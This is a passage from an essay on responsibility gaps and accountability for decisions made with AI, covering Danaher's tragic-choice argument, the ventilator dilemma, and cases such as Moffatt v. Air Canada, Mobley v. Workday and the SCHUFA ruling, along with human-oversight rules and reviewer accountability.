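Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of such a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and machines can't deserve blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. There is no responsibility gap in either case. More controversially, Tigard suggests that we might hold some machines responsible in some ways. He points out, in a passage quoted in *Find the Gap* (2024), that we often hold others to account so that they will learn from their mistakes, and not because they deserve to suffer.

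Accepting the second half of the dilemma seems to mean accepting that there is a responsibility gap, in the sense most people give the term. Nobody complains of a gap when lightning strikes a house, because lightning isn't doing a job that a person used to do. But a family can blame a careless surgeon who kills a patient, so whether or not we call it a gap, they have lost something if a machine makes the same mistake and nobody is to blame.

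Tracing the harm to a person is more promising. Danaher describes Sven Nyholm's view that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, much as they can for human subordinates, even if they don't control every step. Others compare machines to trained animals. A woman who lets her dog off the lead can be responsible if it bites someone, even if she didn't know it would.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist thinks a tumour may be malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his is confident that it is benign. He may have been wrong in several earlier disagreements with it, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. We can easily trace the decision to the radiologist, but he followed the track-record argument, and blaming him seems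 unfair.

He can still explain why he trusted the system, and the hospital can explain why it bought it. So there may be no one to blame here, even though both are answerable for their choices. To close this gap in blame, Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily share some responsibility for harms that aren't strictly their fault.

### One ventilator, two patients

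Danaher would leave some responsibility gaps open. His argument is about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and meeting one doesn't cancel the other. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. Suppose a doctor has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, aged 80 and 50. She has a duty to both and will fail one of them whatever she does.

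Some philosophers deny that such a choice is tragic, arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, or that the doctor should simply save whoever stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then finds out it was a Saturday, he gives up his old belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, choosing Aruba doesn't stop him from wanting to see New York. Moral conflicts seem more like the second case. The patient who dies was a particular person, and saving somebody else doesn't fulfill the doctor's duty to him.

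A critic could reply that this shows only how the doctor feels. Danaher admits he can't resolve the dispute, but he thinks people's uncertainty about how to rank the values is enough, since it leaves them with much the same burden.

He describes three ways of coping with it:

- **Illusionism.** The doctor tells herself that the younger patient obviously came first and there is nothing to regret. This lets her get on with treating people, but she is hiding the truth from herself, and the comfort may not last.
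- **Delegation.** She asks someone else to decide, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a field. That person then carries the burden, and if she always does this, her own moral judgement may weaken.
- **Responsibilisation.** She decides and lives with the result. This is honest and exercises her judgement, but it can bring lasting guilt, and people who would have chosen differently may punish her for it.

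Delegating the choice to a machine could cause less distress than delegating it to another person, because a machine doesn't suffer when it chooses between the patients. Danaher thinks this works only if we don't then trace responsibility for the choice back to the doctor. She has to be able to tell herself beforehand that the choice isn't hers to make.

He limits the claim to tragic choices, and to cases where we are confident that the system is reliable and deals with the moral trade-offs involved. He adds that people must still make enough hard choices themselves to keep their moral judgement in practice. He also assumes that the machine doesn't suffer, and considers this a safe assumption for present technology.

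Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who has argued for closing accountability gaps, reviewed the paper sympathetically in Jotwell (2022). She thinks its reasoning could apply to the people who check social media posts for violent or abusive material. If software did the job equally well, they wouldn't have to see any of it. That would be a gain, but it doesn't require a responsibility gap. Much of their distress comes from looking at the material, and a company could have software check the posts while remaining responsible for every removal.

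### Three objections and Danaher's replies

One objection is that using the machine is itself a choice. Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for the outcome. On his view, hospital managers who have a machine divide the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves.

Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice would not have been. The farmers aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line. But they agreed to use him and can ask him for his reasons, so he has taken on the responsibility they gave up. A machine can't take on responsibility, and the patients never agreed to let one decide.

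Danaher also replies that nobody should take the blame for a tragic choice. This is more convincing, but it has little to do with machines. If the doctor doesn't deserve blame for saving only one of two patients, she doesn't deserve it even when she makes the choice herself. Danaher hopes machines will help break our habit of blaming people in her position. They might, but in experiments so far, machines haven't clearly protected people from blame better than other people do.

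Danaher's argument might also excuse agency laundering. He answers that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, there is nothing of value to launder. This answer is incomplete, because the department chair wronged her colleagues even if her decision was good. His other suggestions are better. He wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether a choice really is tragic and whether a machine should make it. He also suggests a public insurance fund that could compensate victims of serious, unexpected harm without anyone having to prove fault. But people have to answer for what they conclude in the open discussion, so this safeguard leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the one he set out to defend.

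The remaining objection is that machines can make tragic choices harder to ignore. Danaher's example is the dispute over whether COMPAS risk scores were unfair to Black defendants. An invented case shows why such disputes are hard to settle. Suppose police would rearrest 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A program's labels mean the same in both groups, because 60 per cent of those labelled "high risk" would be rearrested and 10 per cent of those labelled "low risk" would be. To achieve this, it has to label 80 people in the first group "high risk" and 20 in the second. Of the 50 people in the first group whom police would not rearrest, 32 (64 per cent) get the "high risk" label. In the second group, 8 of the 80 such people (10 per cent) get it.

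Labels can be equally reliable and still have very unequal rates of false alarm. A judge working from instinct may never notice this conflict, but a programmer who has to write down a rule may have to choose between equal reliability and equal rates of false alarm.

Danaher accepts that machines can have this effect, but says that developers can build systems that don't reveal how they weigh things, and that this is sometimes better because it spares people the burden. This is his weakest reply, because a hospital that can't tell how a system weighs age against fairness can hardly be confident that it handles the trade-off well, which was one of his own conditions. The hospital would also be using the machine to support an illusion, while patients bore the risk of its mistakes. Somebody at the hospital should be able to see how the system weighs these things, even if the doctor at the bedside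 may not need to.

### Drawing lots

Danaher also considers whether we need a machine at all, since the doctor could toss a coin. He cites Perry and Zarsky's work on lotteries in the law and gives the example of three sailors on a raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. If they draw lots, nobody has to say whose life is worth least.

He replies that machines can help to run large lotteries, and that we often want more than chance. When a government divides money between hospitals, some plans are better than others, and there may be too many facts for a person to consider. He is right about the facts, since software might forecast how many patients each plan would help and rule out any plan that is worse for everyone. But if the remaining plans help different people, choosing between them requires a judgment about what matters, and nobody has shown that a machine is an authority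 on that.

The ventilator shows where the forecast stops. Suppose the 50-year-old has a 60 per cent chance of surviving with it and the 80-year-old has a 40 per cent chance, and that neither will survive without it. The hospital could follow at least three rules:

| Rule | Expected survivors in 100 such pairs | Older patient's chance of getting the ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever is more likely to survive | 60 | 0% |
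| Toss a coin | 50 | 50% |
| Draw lots weighted by chance of survival | 52 | 40% |

If the forecasts are accurate, the hospital knows that tossing a coin would lead to about ten more deaths in a hundred pairs. It still has to decide whether giving both patients an equal chance is worth the extra deaths. Many people would say no. They might answer differently if the chances were 51 and 49 per cent, when the coin would lead to only one more death in a hundred pairs.

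A lottery spares the doctor from having to choose which patient loses, and it does so honestly because nobody claims that the patient should have lost. The patient's family can watch the draw. The hospital still has to explain why it used a lottery and who was in it.

A screen that ranks the two patients would relieve her for a different reason, because she would think its judgement was better than hers. She may be right if the ranking reflects only their chances of survival and the system has a good record with similar patients. But if the ranking also includes an unstated view of how much age or fairness should count, the hospital is presenting a value judgement as expertise. The diviner who declared a man's old house site unlucky did something similar, since his answer may have been no better informed than a coin toss.

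A forecast can honestly relieve a doctor of some of the burden of a choice, provided the hospital says what the forecast covers. For example, the hospital could announce in advance that the patient with the better chance of survival will get the ventilator, and that staff will toss a coin if the chances are within five percentage points of each other. An AI system would estimate the chances and the doctor would apply the rule, so she wouldn't have to choose between her patients. The hospital would be responsible for the rule.

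Institutions may prefer a score that looks like expertise, because chance makes poor cover, as the die in the Zurich experiment showed.

### A person who bears the weight

Danaher is mainly concerned about the person who has to make the choice, while Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is more concerned about the person it affects. She argues that someone who faces life in prison, or who can't get cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a human who understands what it will mean for them and tells them so.

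Her argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are moral agents like us. A machine might pass the same sentence as the best judge, but Susienka thinks it can't recognise the defendant as an equal, because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability. The defendant therefore misses out on this respect even when the sentence is correct. This gap differs from the one Matthias describes, which appears when something goes wrong.

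She thinks people who hand over such decisions lose something too. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law is just. If citizens leave more and more of these judgements to machines, they may stop feeling responsible for their society's rules.

A human signature may not prevent this. Susienka doubts that people who oversee an AI system would overrule it often, and they could end up taking the blame for it. Frances Walter's case supports this doubt, since the medical director cited the program's forecast despite what Walter's medical notes said.

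Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, and that people deserve a judgement about themselves, not a report about others like them. A good human doctor also relies on how similar patients have fared. A patient can still reasonably ask that somebody look for the ways in which she differs from them.

Showing patients respect by having a person decide can also mean that fewer of them survive. If using a machine's forecasts saved ten more people in every hundred pairs, many patients would accept a less personal decision for a better chance of living. Susienka accepts that letting AI decide may sometimes be the best option available, and that people who have suffered from biased judges might prefer it. She wants the public to debate which decisions should carry a right to a human decision-maker.

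Her view and Danaher's conflict most sharply over the ventilator, because bearing the weight of the choice is what hurts the doctor. The hospital can reduce the conflict by dividing the work. The doctor could follow the published rule, and someone who helped write it could meet with the family of the patient who didn't get the ventilator, explain why, and listen to them. That person would have a painful conversation but no reason to feel guilty. The family would have someone to question, which they wouldn't if the hospital let the machine decide everything.

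### Hard choices and missing facts

Danaher's argument applies to choices that would still be hard if we knew everything that would happen. Even with perfect forecasts for both patients, the doctor would have to choose which one gets the only ventilator. Sartre's student could have known exactly how the war would end and still been torn between fighting for France and staying with his mother.

Most of what Marta wants from her chatbot is different, because much of the difficulty would disappear if she knew that the start-up would survive and that she would be happy there. She might still feel torn about leaving her colleagues just before the audit, and that part of her choice could be tragic in a small way. But the 70 per cent forecast concerns a fact she doesn't have. When she trusts it without question, she avoids the work of reading the contract and looking up the firm's funding, rather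 than a tragic choice.

People could easily stretch the idea of a tragic choice. Danaher counts choosing between two good charities as one, and by that standard almost any decision that leaves someone worse off would qualify. An insurer could say that every refusal of cover is a tragic choice between one patient's care and everyone else's premiums.

Even a tragic choice includes some questions that have correct answers. If the 80-year-old's chance of survival is really 70 per cent and the hospital used 40 because it never tested its forecasting system, he lost the ventilator because of an ordinary mistake.

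## What keeps people and institutions answerable for decisions made with AI?

If a hospital gives a ventilator to the wrong patient because nobody tested its forecasting system, the family of the patient who should have had it will get an explanation only if somebody at the hospital has to provide one. A well-known rule would keep such decisions away from machines. A page from a 1979 IBM training course apparently warned staff that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

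The page's history is unclear. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces it to someone who found it among their father's work papers and seems to have first posted it on Twitter in 2017. A flood later destroyed the original, and an IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy. IBM's website still quotes the rule at the top of *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on whether companies need a person to make the final decision.

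A commenter on Andy Masley's blog disputes the rule's premise, arguing that the whole purpose of accountability is to change bad behaviour, and that developers can change an AI system's behaviour by training it. Retraining may protect future patients, but it doesn't give the family of a patient already harmed an explanation or compensation.

Even if computers can't be held accountable, it doesn't follow that they should never make decisions, because a person can answer for what they do. A supermarket can let software reorder its milk as long as a manager answers for the waste. A more sensible version of the IBM rule is that every decision needs a person who will answer for it. But if that person is a benefits clerk who signs 300 refusals a day, all proposed by a machine, the arrangement would satisfy the IBM rule, since on paper a human being has made every decision.

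Companies facing complaints have tried both ways out. Some blame the system, and others point to a human being who supposedly made the decision.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket immediately and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the cheaper fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

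Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Those words are his description of what the argument implied, though people often quote them as Air Canada's own. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about $812, including interest and fees.

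Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had treated the chatbot more or less as an oracle, and the tribunal found that reasonable. An airline is the authority on its own fares, but Marta couldn't make that argument for trusting a general chatbot's opinion of a start-up.

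The ruling is a weak precedent. In a message to other lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, written five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. But it's hard to see how a deeper analysis would have favoured the airline.

### "Our customers decide"

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023.

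Workday's defence is the opposite of Air Canada's. A spokesperson told ITPro that Workday's tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered an early form of this defence. American employment discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that if employers hand a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants, to an outside company, that company can be liable as their agent, whether it does the work with people or with software.

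At the hearing, Lin asked Workday to imagine a seller who secretly designs a tool to screen out applicants who went to a historically Black college, and employers who use it without knowing this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable. Lin wrote that accepting Workday's argument would let companies escape liability by saying they had handed the decision to someone else, or to AI.

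Lin went further on 22 June 2026, when she rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California law should depend on whether its customers were liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She ruled that, if the claims are true, Workday is directly liable for its own part in the screening, which it allegedly runs from its California headquarters. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff hadn't asked permission to add it.

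In both rulings, Lin was deciding whether the claims could go ahead, so she assumed the alleged facts were true. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. In November 2026, Workday asked her to stop the applicants from suing as a group. In a brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also wants her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argues, among other things, that each customer sets up the software differently and that there is no proof its tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin plans to hold a hearing on the proposed class action in March.

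Workday reasonably distinguishes an applicant whose employer ignored the software from one whose employer rejected everybody with a low score. But an applicant can't tell which happened to her without records that only the employer and Workday have, and few people would sue over a single rejection to get them. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi* adds that, according to experts, many applicants may not know that an employer uses AI.

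Evidence about the software's reliability can stay hidden as well. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously for bias. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that a judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday needn't give the plaintiffs its test data, because its lawyers had selected the data and legal privilege protected it. Workday is entitled to that protection, but an employer who had to justify trusting the software would need evidence it could show people.

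### When a score is already the decision

A similar dispute has reached the EU's highest court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision, and demand that a human step in.

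The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could let a computer decide and have an employee approve the result. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. When the woman asked about her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

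The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The EU court rejected SCHUFA's argument, according to the National Law Review. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as saying that too low a score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the court read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The case then went back to a German court, which, Michalsons notes, had to decide whether national law allowed an exception.

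This closes much of the loophole, because it depends on how the lender uses the score instead of who makes the final decision. Oddly, it also means that the same score, calculated in the same way, may be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score, but only information when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that also considers savings and income and often lends to people with low scores. SCHUFA would have to find out how its customers use its scores to know its own legal duties. That may be a good thing, since a company that sells forecasts about people ought to know what buyers do with them.

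### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act tries to ensure in advance that human review will be effective. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Their makers must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override the output or decide not to use the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

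These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the changes took effect in July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A separate proposal would have weakened Article 22 of the GDPR, but a draft compromise between member states left it out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a group that campaigns for digital rights.

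Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of the Article 14 requirements, since wrong suggestions misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. The power to override is more useful, provided the reviewer has some way of telling when to use it.

California also acted in September 2026, with a law on firing decisions that AI makes alone. Any such rule depends on how courts read "alone". If a manager looks at a screen for ten seconds and clicks "approve", a person has taken part, just as a person presses the button at the bank. The SCHUFA judgment suggests it would be better to ask the employer how often managers keep someone the system selected for dismissal.

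### How a reviewer can make things worse

Ben Green thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are bad at. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. A government may find it easy to defend a program that "supports" an official in cutting off people's benefits, even if it could never defend letting the program cut them off itself.

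Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. This seems right but incomplete, because a public debate before a program starts can't help a person whose file contains a typing error.

Even a useless reviewer can give the institution someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

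Responsibility in real cases is usually shared. Bonderud describes a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode that killed a motorcyclist in April 2024. Police arrested the driver, who admitted looking at a phone even though Tesla required active supervision. The driver could have put the phone down and so deserves some of the blame. But a company that designs a car to drive itself most of the time and relies on a bored human to catch its rare mistakes can expect some drivers to look away.

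Montgomery (2026) argues in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that institutions switch between blaming the system and blaming the reviewer, depending on which gets them out of trouble. This accurately describes a company that tells applicants the computer rejected them and tells the regulator that a manager did. It is unfair to an employer whose managers read the applications and often disagree with the software. Both employers' records may show a human approval for every rejection.

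### A reviewer who can refuse

Green's evidence counts against asking people to watch a machine and guess when it is wrong. It doesn't show that review is useless when the reviewer has enough time, information and power.

If a program proposes 300 benefit refusals and a clerk has a working day of seven and a half hours to review them, she has 90 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can read 45. The agency could hire six more clerks, or it could admit that nobody reviews most refusals and have her concentrate on some of them. The best ones to choose are probably those where the applicant objects, because the applicant may know something that the program doesn't, such as that she was in hospital on the day she missed her appointment.

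The clerk needs the power to refuse the program's proposal as well as information. If refusing means filling in a form and explaining herself to a supervisor, while agreeing takes one click, she will agree more often than she should. Agencies could ask for a sentence of explanation whether she agrees or refuses.

If a reviewer accepts 98 per cent of an AI program's proposals, the program may be very good or she may not be reading them. The agency can find out by adding twenty proposals that it knows contain serious mistakes, and making sure that none of them takes effect. If she catches seventeen, her review is a useful check, but if she catches only two, the agency should stop telling people that a human being checks every case. Airports similarly test their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good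 result is less informative than a bad one.

### Answerable for what?

People may also check more carefully if they expect to explain themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants could err by missing a problem because the aid didn't mention it, or by following the aid's instruction even though more reliable instruments contradicted it.

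Participants made fewer of these mistakes when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other parts of the job didn't have the same benefit. This makes sense, since someone who has to account for her speed will try to be fast.

But an earlier study with professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), found that telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer mistakes, but they may simply have been more careful people. The two studies, both much older than the systems people now use, make it plausible that accountability helps, but they don't show how much it would help a clerk or a doctor who works with a chatbot.

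According to Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about how they decided and not only about the result. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and people who have already decided tend to defend themselves.

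Many workplaces hold people answerable for the wrong thing. If STAT's reporting is right, naviHealth made its employees answer for disagreeing with its program, and fear of a lawsuit can also push a radiologist to agree with an AI. A hospital could instead review a random sample of her decisions every month, including the ones that turned out well, and ask what she looked at before she agreed or disagreed.

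### Reasons from officials

The case for giving reasons is stronger in government than in business. A customer who dislikes Air Canada's answers can fly with another airline, but someone who loses a disability benefit can't apply to another state. The official who took the benefit away is also using power that belongs to the public, including that person.

The law sometimes makes public bodies answer for the reasons behind their decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's decision by the grounds on which the agency acted, not by better reasons its lawyers offer later.

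An official may not need to have thought of the reasons herself. Ministers sign letters they didn't write and announce policies they only half understand. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that civil servants can take decisions in a minister's name, because the minister answers for them to Parliament. If Ulf Kristersson may use an argument from an adviser, it seems arbitrary to forbid him to use one from a chatbot.

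An official may take a reason for a decision from an AI system, as long as she can then defend it. Suppose a planning officer refuses a family permission to build a house by a river. She can defend the refusal by explaining that the council doesn't allow houses where the yearly risk of flooding is above 1 per cent, and that a model with a good record on this river estimates the risk to theirs at 3 per cent. She calculated neither number, but she can show the family the model's record, and voters can ask councillors at the next election why they chose 1 per cent. She couldn't defend the refusal by saying only that the system recommended it.

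A chatbot makes this kind of explanation easy to fake. The officer could refuse permission because the system recommended it, or because she dislikes the family, and then have a chatbot write three good paragraphs about flooding. Readers could once assume that an official who wrote a careful explanation had at least thought about the case while writing it.

One way to test whether a stated reason is the real one is to see what the person does when it turns out to be false. If the family proves that the model has the wrong height for their land and the true flood risk is 0.5 per cent, an officer who meant what she wrote will reconsider. If she defends the same decision the next day with a good argument about traffic, flooding probably wasn't her reason.

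The family got the flood risk corrected only because the officer had told them what her decision depended on. Explanations like hers therefore matter even if, as some philosophers would object, citizens need correct decisions more than they need sincere officials, since a thoughtful letter doesn't help someone who wrongly loses a benefit buy food.

### One decision on one page

Reasons for a decision are harder to fake if someone writes them down before the outcome is known. A hypothetical care home manager who receives a flood warning could record hers in a few minutes.

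| Entry | What the manager writes at 1:30 p.m. |
|---|---|
| Question | Should we move all 40 residents to the school on the hill before tonight's high water? |
| Forecast | At 1 p.m. the flood system gave a 20 per cent chance that water will get into the building tonight. |
| Evidence of reliability | The system has made 60 earlier forecasts of between 15 and 25 per cent for buildings on this river. Water got in after 13 of them (22 per cent). They come from only nine storms, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. |
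| Values applied | Moving everyone will probably leave one person seriously hurt or ill. A flood with everyone inside would probably do that to ten. I count these harms equally, so I would move people at any risk above 10 per cent. |
| Person answerable | Helen Price, manager. I have decided to move everyone by 5 p.m. |
| What would reverse it | A new forecast below 10 per cent before we leave, or a shortage of ambulances that would make moving people likely to harm more than two of them. |

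The calculation is the same as for the sandbags. With a 20 per cent chance of harming ten people, the expected number harmed is two, compared with one if everybody moves. Even if the forecast is right, there will be no flood four times out of five. When somebody then asks why Price moved forty frail people up a hill for nothing, she can show them what she knew at half past one.

If the company behind the flood system had refused to release its earlier forecasts, Price would have had to leave the third row empty. She might still have decided to go, but she would have had to explain why she relied on a system whose record she couldn't see.

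The page can't prove that she thought about any of this. She could have asked a chatbot to fill it in, but then she would probably struggle to answer if a resident's daughter asked where the 10 per cent came from.

Suppose the daughter knows that two people broke a hip the last time the home moved everyone, and a third caught pneumonia. If three is a better estimate than one of how many people a move would harm, Price should move people only when the risk is above 30 per cent, and tonight they should stay where they are. The daughter can point this out without knowing anything about flood models, but only if she sees the page before five o'clock.
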